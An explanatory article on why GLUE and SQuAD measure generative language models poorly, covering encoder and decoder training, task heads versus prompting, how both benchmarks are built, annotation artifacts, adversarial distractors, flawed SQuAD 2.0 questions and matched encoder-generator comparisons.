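# Why GLUE and SQuAD are poor tests of generative language models, and what is used instead

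## Encoders, generators and two ways of testing them

GLUE and SQuAD are English-language tests of how well a language model understands text. In GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation, 2018), the model gives a label or a similarity score for one or two sentences. In SQuAD (Stanford Question Answering Dataset, 2016), it finds the stretch of a Wikipedia passage that answers a question. Both tests were most widely used when the leading models, above all Google's BERT, turned text into numbers that a small additional program interpreted. The best-known models now write text, and many in the field think GLUE and SQuAD measure such models badly.

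Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained both kinds of model and gave them no tests in common. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes their work on spreading a single very large model over many processors. To show that their method worked, they trained three models in the style of OpenAI's GPT-2, which writes text, and three in the style of BERT. The largest had 8.3 billion and 3.9 billion parameters respectively (parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts). They tested the GPT-2-style models, without further training, on WikiText103, which measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. They tested the BERT-style models on two GLUE tasks called MNLI and QQP, two versions of SQuAD, and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from examinations. They trained each of these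 models further on each task, after searching for good training settings, and reported the median of five runs.

The paper does not explain why the team used two sets of tests, or why it did not test the GPT-2-style models on SQuAD. The appendix calls the WikiText measure a natural one for models that assign probabilities to whole texts, and presents LAMBADA as a test for left-to-right models. Most readers in 2019 would probably not have asked for a reason, because the two kinds of model produce different kinds of output.

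### What each kind of model returns

Both kinds of model work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less"; GPT-2 has 50,257. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT), and each layer revises every vector based on the others, a process called attention. This design, the transformer, began in machine translation, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. BERT keeps only the encoder, while GPT-2 keeps only the decoder. Models like GPT-2 are called decoders, autoregressive models or generators.

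In an encoder, each token can draw on the tokens on both sides of it, while in a generator it can draw only on those before it. A mask enforces this limit by setting the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Because a token's weight grows with the exponential of its score, later tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

The two kinds therefore need different training. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates encoder training with the sentence "my dog is hairy". A program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, in this case "hairy". Eight times out of ten it replaces the word with a blank, once it substitutes a random word such as "apple", and once it leaves the word unchanged. The encoder then has to predict the original word from the text on both sides. If no words were hidden, the training would be useless,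 because a network that reads in both directions could see the word it had to predict. The random and unchanged words are included because blanks don't appear in the text the model is later used on, and training only on blanks would leave it slightly less suited to that text.

A generator needs no blanks. It predicts "dog" from "my", "is" from "my dog", and "hairy" from "my dog is", and training pushes up the product

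P(my) × P(dog | my) × P(is | my dog) × P(hairy | my dog is),

which is the probability of the whole sentence. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a special case of masked training in which the blank covers everything to the right. The relation does not run the other way. An encoder's guesses each depend on words on both sides, so they do not multiply into a probability for the sentence.

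Megatron-LM reports a perplexity on held-out text of 1.16 for its largest BERT-style model and 9.27 for its largest GPT-2-style model (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The two scores come from different tasks, so they do not show that the encoder predicts language eight times better. The encoder fills in scattered blanks with most of the sentence in view, while the generator has to predict every token from only the text before it. The models also use different vocabularies.

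Given "my dog is hairy" again after training, the encoder returns one vector for each token, plus one for a marker that BERT places in front of every text. The vector for "dog" now reflects that the dog is hairy, but the encoder's output contains no words and so no written answer. The generator returns a probability for every token that might come next, presumably a high one for a full stop and a very low one for "apple". Repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running the model again produces writing. The generator also computes a vector for "dog", but that vector would be the same if the sentence had ended in "bald".

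Encoders can generate text, though awkwardly. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) did this by placing three blanks at the end of a passage, filling in the first, and repeating the process.

### Task heads, fine-tuning and prompts

Researchers get an answer from an encoder's vectors by adding a task head, a small layer whose output has the form the task requires. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT's head for MNLI multiplies the front marker's vector by a table with one row of weights for each of the three labels. This gives each label a score, and the label with the highest score is the answer. In the smaller BERT, the table adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the model's 110 million.

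SQuAD's head is smaller still. It consists of two vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. If Tᵢ is the encoder's vector for the token at position i, a stretch of the passage from position i to position j gets the score

S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, with j no earlier than i,

and the stretch with the highest score wins. A head like this cannot produce a word that is absent from the passage, and a SQuAD question never calls for one.

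The new weights start out untrained, so the next step is fine-tuning, which trains the head and the whole model together on labelled examples of one task. This produces a separate copy of the model for every task. Fine-tuning takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues report that each of their results needs an hour or less on a single specialised Google processor. Getting enough labelled examples is harder, because a task usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, as Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

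Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, a generator with 175 billion parameters, by prompting, which means stating the task in the input and leaving the model's weights unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a word into French. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples, typically 10 to 100, as many as fit within GPT-3's input limit of 2,048 tokens. The model's continuation is its answer. For multiple-choice questions, the team instead appended each option to the question, computed the probability the model assigned to it, and chose the most probable option. They usually averaged over tokens so that short options had no advantage. Where a dataset used the labels 0 and 1, they replaced them with words like "False" and "True", whose meaning the model can use. Scores obtained by prompting depend partly on such wording choices, which do not arise with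 a task head.

Generators can be tested on GLUE, since mathematically either kind of model can use a head or a prompt. In 2018, OpenAI fine-tuned its first GPT, which held the best results on many GLUE tasks until BERT arrived.

Generators also differ in their stage of training. GPT-3 is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. It continued with three more requests for stories, which is a reasonable guess at what follows such a line on a web page. The team trained GPT-3 further on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of the model's own answers. The resulting model, InstructGPT, has the same architecture, but it began the frog's story when given the same request.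 The team picked this prompt to illustrate the difference. In 85% of comparisons, hired judges preferred InstructGPT's output to that of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The same training that raised people's ratings of the model lowered its score on SQuAD. Mixing in some of the original next-token training reversed part of the drop, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on the second version of SQuAD. The model may have become worse at reading, or it may only have lost the habit of giving the short answers that SQuAD rewards. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

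### Three separate complaints

Calling GLUE and SQuAD poor tests of generators can mean three things, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that the answer format does not suit generators, which can be tested by giving encoders and generators the same task. The second is that the tests no longer separate strong models, which can be checked by looking at the spread of scores at the top of the rankings. The third is that the tests leave out most of what people use generators for, which can be checked against records of what users ask for.

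GLUE's original purpose lends some support to the complaint about format. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes it as the accepted platform for evaluating "general-purpose sentence encoders". Researchers still use it that way. Weller and colleagues trained pairs of models, up to a billion parameters in size, that differ only in the direction of attention and the training objective. They then tested the encoders on GLUE and on document search, and the generators zero-shot on LAMBADA and nine other tasks, much as the Nvidia team had done six years earlier. This custom is weak evidence for the complaint, and their paper is more useful where it gives each kind of model the other's tests. On MNLI an encoder of 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a generator of 400 million scored 88.2. The generator is at a disadvantage, since it needed more than twice the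 size to come within a point, but a score of 88 shows that it can take the test. The comparison also tells us more about the effect of reading in one direction than about answer format, which only prompting tests directly.

GLUE also became too easy for strong models, a problem that is not specific to generators. The average score on GLUE was 70.0 when the test appeared. In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, put the best system at 83.9 and lightly trained crowdworkers at 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, reported that systems had passed the level of non-expert humans, and offered a harder set of tasks. The systems that raised GLUE scores included BERT, an encoder for which the test's format was ideal.

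Free-form answers would not have prevented this. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and called one saturated when its leading models no longer differ reliably. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 show high or very high saturation, and benchmarks with open-ended answers are no less saturated than those with fixed options. The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index handles test size. To keep very large test sets from dominating, it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.8, which counts as high; with all 10,000 questions counted, it would be almost zero. When the team recalculated the index using every benchmark's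 full question count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, but their order hardly changed, so the comparison between benchmarks is more reliable than the total.

The best early evidence for the complaint about coverage comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who had contractors sort the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%. The team puts classification and question answering together at about 18%, but most of that is questions without a passage to consult. Classification and questions about a supplied text, the two categories closest to GLUE and SQuAD, made up 3.5% and 2.6%. These requests came from an experimental web page in the early days of such models, so the exact shares have surely shifted. Later figures for ChatGPT also support the complaint. In a summary by United Nations University,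 practical guidance accounts for around 29% of conversations and the search for information for 24%.

Newer tests can be open to this complaint too. *GLGE* (2020) noted that no general benchmark at the time was designed for generation, and provided eight tasks, including summarization and dialogue. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) listed six common uses of language models, including reviewing a user's work and putting data in order, and identified suitable benchmarks for only four. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that benchmarks in general, including GLUE, are often weak proxies for the results people want from a system in use. The complaint also applies to WikiText and LAMBADA, since people rarely ask an assistant for the last word of a passage. Shoeybi and colleagues named free-text question answering, summarization and conversation as tasks on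 which the abilities of large models still had to be shown, and left them to future work.

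## How GLUE and SQuAD are built

GLUE is a set of nine English tasks that researchers considered hard, built mostly from existing datasets (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). The tasks share a common format, and a website scores the answers. In each task, the model receives one sentence or a pair of sentences.

| Task | Input | Output | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
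| CoLA | a sentence | grammatical or not | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | a sentence from a film review | positive or negative | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy |
| MRPC | two sentences from the news | same meaning or not | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | two sentences | similarity from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | same meaning or not | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy and F1 |
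| MNLI | two sentences | second follows, contradicts, or neither | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy, on familiar and on new kinds of text |
| QNLI | a question and a Wikipedia sentence | sentence contains the answer or not | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy |
| RTE | two sentences | second follows or not | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | a sentence with a pronoun, and one with the pronoun replaced | second follows or not | 634 | 146 | accuracy |

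MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI are natural language inference tasks, in which the model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). QNLI is adapted from SQuAD and uses one sentence of the passage instead of the whole passage. WNLI is adapted from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns. For example, given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a model would have to decide whether "The trophy is too big" follows.

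To get an official score, researchers run their model on the test questions and upload its answers. The correct labels for four of the tasks have never been public, and the site accepts only two submissions a day from each user, which makes it hard to tune a model to the hidden answers. If a task has two metrics, the site averages them, and the GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores.

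### What "model-agnostic" covers

Wang and colleagues call GLUE "model-agnostic". Unlike SentEval, an earlier collection that accepts only models that turn each sentence into a single vector, GLUE was meant to be open even to models with "no explicit vector or symbolic representations for sentences whatsoever". The label is correct about which models may enter, because the website receives a file of answers and cannot detect what kind of model produced them. The later description of GLUE as a platform for sentence encoders is therefore narrower than what its designers intended.

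Their simplest baseline, though, is exactly such an encoder. It is a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, once forwards and once backwards. For a pair of sentences it produces one vector u for the first and one vector v for the second, and neither vector depends on the other sentence. A small classifier then receives

[u; v; |u−v|; u*v],

which is the two vectors, the absolute difference between them and their product, number by number, joined end to end. If u were (0.9, −0.2) and v were (0.8, 0.5), the difference would be (0.1, 0.7) and the product (0.72, −0.10), and the classifier would work from eight numbers. In the real baseline each vector has 3,000 numbers, so the classifier works from 12,000. The difference and the product make it easier to see where the sentences agree. Even so, all comparison has to wait until the network has squeezed each sentence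 into a fixed set of numbers. A second version of the baseline compares the sentences word by word before classifying them. BERT goes further in the same direction: it reads both sentences as one text, and attention connects their words in every layer.

Generative models can be tested on GLUE, as the first GPT was, but the tasks restrict the form of their answers. Eight tasks require one of two or three labels, and STS-B requires a number. No task requires a model to write a sentence, so a GLUE score doesn't measure whether it can. In the same year as GLUE, another group published decaNLP, which turned ten tasks, including summarization and writing database queries, into question answering. Wang and colleagues judged decaNLP more ambitious but less immediately practical, and kept to tasks and methods already in use.

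GLUE was also designed for systems that train on its tasks. The stated aim was for a system to share most of its knowledge across the nine tasks and keep some components specific to each. Some tasks, such as RTE, have few examples, so that training a separate model from scratch for every task would not be competitive. BERT did not yet exist, but a pretrained encoder with a small task head fits this design almost perfectly. Although GLUE accepts any architecture, a generator that works from a prompt is at a disadvantage because it leaves most of the training data unused.

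### What a GLUE score can hide

On MRPC, a model can get a respectable score without reading anything. The task is to decide whether two news sentences mean the same, and 68% of the pairs do. The metrics are accuracy and F1, which combines two proportions. Precision, p, is the share of the pairs called paraphrases that really are paraphrases. Recall, r, is the share of the real paraphrases that the model finds. Then

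F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

If the MRPC test set has the same share of paraphrases as the whole collection, a program that always answers "paraphrase" has an accuracy of 68%. Its precision is 0.68 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.68 / 1.68, or about 81 on GLUE's scale of 0 to 100. The BiLSTM baseline, which was trained on MRPC, scored 69.3 in accuracy and 79.4 in F1. GLUE averages the two scores, which gives the program 74.5 and the BiLSTM 74.4. The best baseline in the paper scored 78.0 and 84.7, an average only about 7 points above the program's.

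The same trick fails on QQP, where the more common answer is "different", at 63% of pairs. A program that always gives that answer has an accuracy of 63 but an F1 of zero, because it never finds a matching pair. F1 depends on which label counts as the positive one, and accuracy depends on how common the labels are. CoLA avoids both problems by using the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for uninformed guessing, whatever the balance of labels. Skip-Thought, an early sentence encoder, scored 0.0 on CoLA but looked much better on MRPC, with an accuracy of 71.7 and an F1 of 80.8.

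STS-B is scored by the correlation between a model's similarity ratings and people's ratings. Correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together, so rating every pair exactly one point too high doesn't lower a model's score.

WNLI is the weakest part of the collection. In its test set, 65.1% of the hypotheses do not follow from the premise, and none of the baselines did better than giving that answer every time. The development set, used to check progress during training, has a more serious flaw because it repeats some training sentences with the opposite label. A model that memorises its training examples therefore tends to get these sentences wrong, and one BiLSTM scored 9.9% on this set. Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their comparison and submitted the majority answer for it. WNLI has only 146 test questions but counts for a ninth of the official score, so each one affects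 the score about as much as 2,700 questions in QQP.

The GLUE average is a poor summary for encoders as well as generators, because the arithmetic is the same for every model. Scores on single tasks are more useful, provided that they are reported with the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

### SQuAD's questions and its two scores

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD by paying online workers to write questions about Wikipedia articles. They drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 ranked highest by a link-based measure, and kept the paragraphs of at least 500 characters. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight each answer in the text. The researchers asked them to write the questions in their own words, and blocked copying and pasting on the web page. This produced 107,785 questions.

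One SQuAD question asks what causes precipitation to fall. The passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", so the answer is "gravity", but a reader has to understand that "under" indicates the cause. Other questions are closer to the passage's wording, and most can be answered from a single sentence. In a manual check of 192 questions, 13.6% required combining several sentences.

Every SQuAD answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. A passage of n words contains n(n+1)/2 spans, so a 120-word passage has 7,260 possible answers. This is far more than a GLUE task offers, but it excludes any answer that isn't worded in the passage. For example, SQuAD can't include a question about how many forms of precipitation a passage lists unless the passage states the number. The team chose spans because they are easier to score than free-form answers. Encoders like BERT did not exist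 yet, so they did not influence this choice. The first system the team tested was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which ranked candidate phrases by features such as the words they shared with the question.

SQuAD has two scores, exact match and F1, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that are otherwise identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It uses the same formula as on MRPC, but here precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and a model answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Without the article, the model's answer has four words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, while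 exact match is zero. Questions in the test set have at least three reference answers from different workers. The model gets its highest score against any of them, and the final F1 is the average over all questions.

The workers disagreed about where an answer begins and ends. When the team scored one worker's answers against the others', exact match was 77.0 and F1 was 86.8, and most of the mismatches concerned unimportant words, as in the monsoon example. The logistic regression picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but matched an answer exactly only 40% of the time. For that model, at least, much of the difficulty of SQuAD lay in finding exactly where the answer starts and ends. A model trained on SQuAD's 87,599 training questions can learn where annotators usually place those boundaries, but a generative model given only a prompt has to guess, and it loses points for giving a correct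 answer in a full sentence.

### Questions without an answer

In the original SQuAD, every question has an answer in the passage, so a model can choose the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. They asked workers to write questions that mention things in the passage and for which the passage contains a plausible wrong answer. For example, one passage on wildlife law mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The new question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

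SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the test, includes unanswerable questions. On these, a model scores 1 if it abstains and 0 if it gives any answer. In the test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains has an F1 of 48.9. The best system in the 2018 paper reached 66.3, only 17.4 points higher. The same design reached 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, the last release of the first version.

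BERT handles both versions with the two vectors S and E described earlier, which score each token as the start and the end of the answer. Training turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ),

where Tᵢ is the encoder's vector for token i and the sum runs over all tokens of the passage. The formula for the end has E in place of S. If the words "falls", "under" and "gravity" had start scores of 0.5, 1 and 4 and were the whole passage, "gravity" would get a probability of 93%. Fine-tuning raises the sum of the logarithms of the two correct probabilities, one for the true start and one for the true end.

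The span with the highest combined score is also the most probable, because the logarithm of each probability is the score minus a constant shared by all tokens. The calculation treats the start and the end as independent, so BERT needs the rule that the end may not come before the start.

For SQuAD 2.0, the marker in front of the text stands for "no answer". If C is its vector, the score for abstaining is S·C + E·C. The model gives an answer only if the best span's score exceeds this by more than a threshold τ:

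max over j ≥ i of (S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ) > S·C + E·C + τ.

If the best span scores 7.5 and no-answer scores 6, the model answers when τ is 1 and abstains when τ is 2. Devlin and colleagues chose the τ that gave the highest F1 on the development set, a part of the data used for such adjustments. About half of the questions in that set are unanswerable, so the choice of τ can matter a great deal. A generator under an ordinary prompt has no such threshold, so how often it abstains depends on the instructions and on the model's own tendencies.

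### Cues in the inference tasks

A model can label more than half of MNLI's test examples correctly while seeing only one of the two sentences in each. Workers were given a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that people do this in predictable ways. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), they trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 53.9% of examples correctly on one MNLI test set and 52.3% on the other, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, an older dataset built by the same method from photo captions. The GLUE team recommends SNLI as extra training data for MNLI.

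The cues come from the writers' habits. People often contradict a sentence by adding "no", "never" or "nobody". They add a purpose or a reason to get a sentence that might be true, and make the original vaguer to get one that is certainly true. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis was that at least three people were there, and the false one was that she was *not* taking money. Some habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines included an example of entailment in which dogs running through a field implied that there were animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the data.

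Gururangan and colleagues then classed the test questions that fastText had got right as easy and the rest as hard, and retested three of the better models of the time. The best scored 77.0% on the first MNLI test set as a whole, 87.6% on its easy part and 64.1% on its hard part. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap does not quite prove this, since a question with an obvious cue may also be easier for a reader who ignores the cue. The best model must also have used more than the cues that fastText had found, because 64% is far above chance with three labels. The experiment does show that a model can score in the fifties on MNLI without doing any inference.

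This fault also affects encoders. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that BERT also did well when fine-tuned on hypotheses alone. This held even for inference questions written by language models, so replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI. Deleting the affected questions is not a simple remedy either, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the answer is something else.

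Any encoder or generator trained on labelled examples can learn these habits. A generator that has seen at most a few solved examples in its prompt has had much less chance to do so. The cues therefore probably inflate the scores of fine-tuned models, including the encoders that people compare with prompted generators.

GLUE contains 1,100 diagnostic inference questions on which this shortcut fails. Wang and colleagues wrote them by making small edits to real sentences and asking about each pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. FastText models trained on hypotheses from SNLI and MNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% respectively, which is close to chance. The best baseline scored 28 on a variant of the Matthews correlation multiplied by 100, while researchers who answered a sample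 of the questions averaged 80. The diagnostic results appear on the website but do not count towards the GLUE score.

### Rules that MNLI rarely punishes

A model that reads both sentences can still take shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines three rules that a model might learn from MNLI, each of which treats a hypothesis as true because its words occur in the premise. The paper reports how many of MNLI's training examples support and contradict each rule. The rules are nested, so the counts in the first row include those in the rows below.

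| Rule: the premise entails any hypothesis that ... | A case where the rule fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

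The team built a test called HANS from sentence templates, with 10,000 examples for each rule. The rule gives the right answer in half of them and the wrong answer in the other half. The team trained BERT and three older models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were nearly perfect where the rules work, but where the rules fail, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on some kinds of sentence. It was right 39% of the time when the hypothesis rearranged the names in a phrase like "the actor and the doctor", but it scored 0% when the subject and object changed places.

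BERT can distinguish a subject from an object in other tests, so McCoy and colleagues attribute its failures on HANS mostly to the training examples. Adding sentences like those in HANS to the training set made the failures less severe, which supports this explanation. By their count, the three rules apply to only about 2,400 of MNLI's 393,000 training examples, or 0.6%. If the test set is similar, a model could get every such case wrong with little effect on its score. HANS is therefore good evidence that MNLI does not detect a serious weakness, but it gives no reason to think that this weakness helps produce high MNLI scores, as the cues in the hypotheses do.

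### Distractors and bad questions in SQuAD

Reading comprehension models also rely on matching words. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. A program wrote the sentence by changing key words in the question, inventing an answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement. For example, it turned a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution into the claim that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer, so the right answer to the question stayed the same.

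Jia and Liang tried this on 1,000 questions with sixteen published systems, and the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Their procedure tries up to five versions of the sentence on each system and keeps the one that lowers the score most. People's F1 also fell under this procedure, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because anyone who answers five times has more chances to make a mistake. A milder version, which adds one of the sentences at random, gives a fairer comparison. People's F1 then fell by about three points to 89.2, while the systems' average fell by almost 29 points to about 47.

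All sixteen systems are older than BERT. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) ran the same attack on BERT-based models. One did better than the others under attack, but mostly because it was better on ordinary questions. Training against small changes to the input added little protection. Training on similar distracting sentences does help, as Rajpurkar and colleagues note, though a model may then learn only to ignore that kind of sentence. High SQuAD scores therefore overstate how well encoders read. The attack does not depend on the model being an encoder, so it could also work on a generative model.

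The last fault is in the questions themselves, and it probably hurts generators more. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 250 random questions from SQuAD 2.0 to a range of leading generators. They checked by hand every question that at least one model had answered differently from the reference. They rejected 86 as badly written or too ambiguous, and found a wrong reference answer in 4 more. Of the 164 questions they kept, 78 had caused no disagreement. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists another 43 as correct after a check and 43 with a changed set of acceptable answers. In most of the questions with changed answers, the original answer was valid but others were too.

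Some of the bad questions result from how SQuAD 2.0 was made. For example, a worker produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by replacing "is" with "isn't" in an existing question. Others are so open that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues had earlier checked a sample of 100 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7% did have an answer. Vendrow and colleagues threw out a third of their sample, partly because they also removed questions that were merely unclear. A third may still be an underestimate, because they did not examine questions on which all the models agreed with the reference.

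The generators averaged 56.2 errors on the original 250 questions and 9.9 on the cleaned set, so the team attributes 82% of the errors to the benchmark. Differences in wording, such as "5" and "five", do not explain this, because another model marked equivalent answers as correct before the errors were counted.

A fine-tuned encoder is tested on the same bad questions, but it has been trained on 43,498 unanswerable questions written by the same group of workers. It may well have learned to abstain when a question contains a clumsy "isn't". A generator that tries to make sense of such a question and answers it gets a zero. Nobody in this study tested an encoder on the cleaned questions, so the size of the encoder's advantage is unknown.

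The 24 generators, all from January 2025 or earlier, made between 3 and 35 errors on the 164 good questions in the cleaned set. Models of that time therefore differed in how well they handled SQuAD's task, and bad questions had obscured much of the difference. This is some evidence against the complaint that strong models have outgrown these tests, though newer models would presumably make fewer errors.

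## Encoders and generators fine-tuned on the same tasks

Researchers can test whether GLUE and SQuAD put generators at a disadvantage by fine-tuning an encoder and a generator on the same examples with the same kind of task head. On SQuAD, there is reason to expect the generator to do worse, because its vector for a word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. Suppose the question is "Who painted the mill?" and the passage is "Ada painted the bridge and Ben painted the mill." BERT's input puts the question before the passage, so a generator that reads the same input can use the question when it computes its vector for "Ada", but not what Ada painted, which comes later. If Ada had painted the mill and Ben the bridge, the right answer would change but the generator's vector for "Ada" would not, so the head would score "Ada" the same in both passages, as the start of the answer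 and as its end. An encoder's vector for "Ada" differs between the two passages, so its head can learn to score the name high when Ada painted the mill and low when she didn't.

The generator can still get both passages right by elimination. If "Ada" always scores 3, "Ben" has to score more than 3 when Ada painted the bridge and less than 3 when she painted the mill. This rule is probably harder to learn, since each name's score has to depend on whether an earlier name was the answer.

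Reading in one direction is mainly a handicap when a head scores each word at its own position. It causes less trouble on tasks that label the whole input, such as MNLI, because a generator's head can use the last token's vector, which can reflect the entire text. BERT's front marker would be useless here, because in a generator it has no earlier tokens to draw on. A generator also avoids the difficulty with SQuAD if it writes its answer, because it starts writing only after it has read the question and the entire passage.

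### BERT and its left-to-right twin

Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT to compare the two. On GLUE without WNLI, they report an average of 79.6 for BERT and 75.1 for GPT. BERT led on every task, with margins ranging from 0.9 points on QQP to 10.4 on RTE. RTE has few training examples, so a model depends more on what it learned in pretraining.

These models differed in more than reading direction. BERT had more pretraining text, a different input representation and its own fine-tuning settings. It also had a second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, in which it predicted whether one stretch of text actually followed another. To separate the effects of these differences, the team trained new versions of the smaller BERT on the same text. One version dropped next-sentence prediction. Another also dropped it and read only from left to right,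 like GPT, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The team then added a BiLSTM, which reads in both directions, on top of the left-to-right model. The scores below are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks, all on development data.

| Model | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| BERT without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
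| Left-to-right model without next-sentence prediction | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| The same left-to-right model with a BiLSTM | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

When neither model was trained with next-sentence prediction, reading left to right lowered scores by less than two points on MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, but by 10.1 points on SQuAD. Adding the BiLSTM, which gives each word's vector some information about the words to its right, recovered 7.1 of those points but did not improve scores on the GLUE tasks. This is good evidence that much of the loss on SQuAD came from scoring words too early, as in the example of Ada and Ben, and not from a poorer understanding of the passage.

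That explanation does not account for the nine-point drop on MRPC, where the task is only to classify whether two sentences have the same meaning. MRPC has about 400 development examples, so chance could explain a few points of the drop, but probably not all nine. On QNLI, removing next-sentence prediction lowered the score by 3.5 points, and restricting the model to left-to-right context lowered it by only another 0.6, so BERT's lead over GPT on that task probably had little to do with using context from both directions.

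OpenAI released its next model, GPT-2, in 2019. The largest version had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues wrote that they planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on GLUE, but that it was unclear whether the extra size and training data would overcome the inefficiency of reading text in one direction, which BERT had demonstrated.

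### Matched models since 2025

BERT's left-to-right counterpart was small by later standards, and newer studies have repeated the comparison with larger models and more text. Weller and colleagues trained pairs of encoders and generators, each model on about two trillion tokens. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored 91.3 on MNLI and the generator scored 88.2. The same encoder also beat a generator with a billion parameters, even after the team gave that generator extra training as an encoder.

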